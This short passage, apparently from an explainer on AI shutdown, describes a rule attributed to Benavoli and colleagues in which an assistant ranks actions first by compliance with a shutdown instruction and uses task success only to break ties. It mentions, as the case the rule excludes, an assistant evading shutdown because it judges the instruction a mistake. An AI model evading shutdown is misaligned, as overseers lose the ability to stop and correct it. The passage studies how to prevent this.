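For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule that doesn't depend on estimating how often people err. The assistant first compares its actions by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and uses how well they accomplish its task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then justify evading shutdown, even if the assistant is sure the instruction is a mistake. The toddler could stop the car under this rule, so the car's designers would still have to decide whose instructions count.
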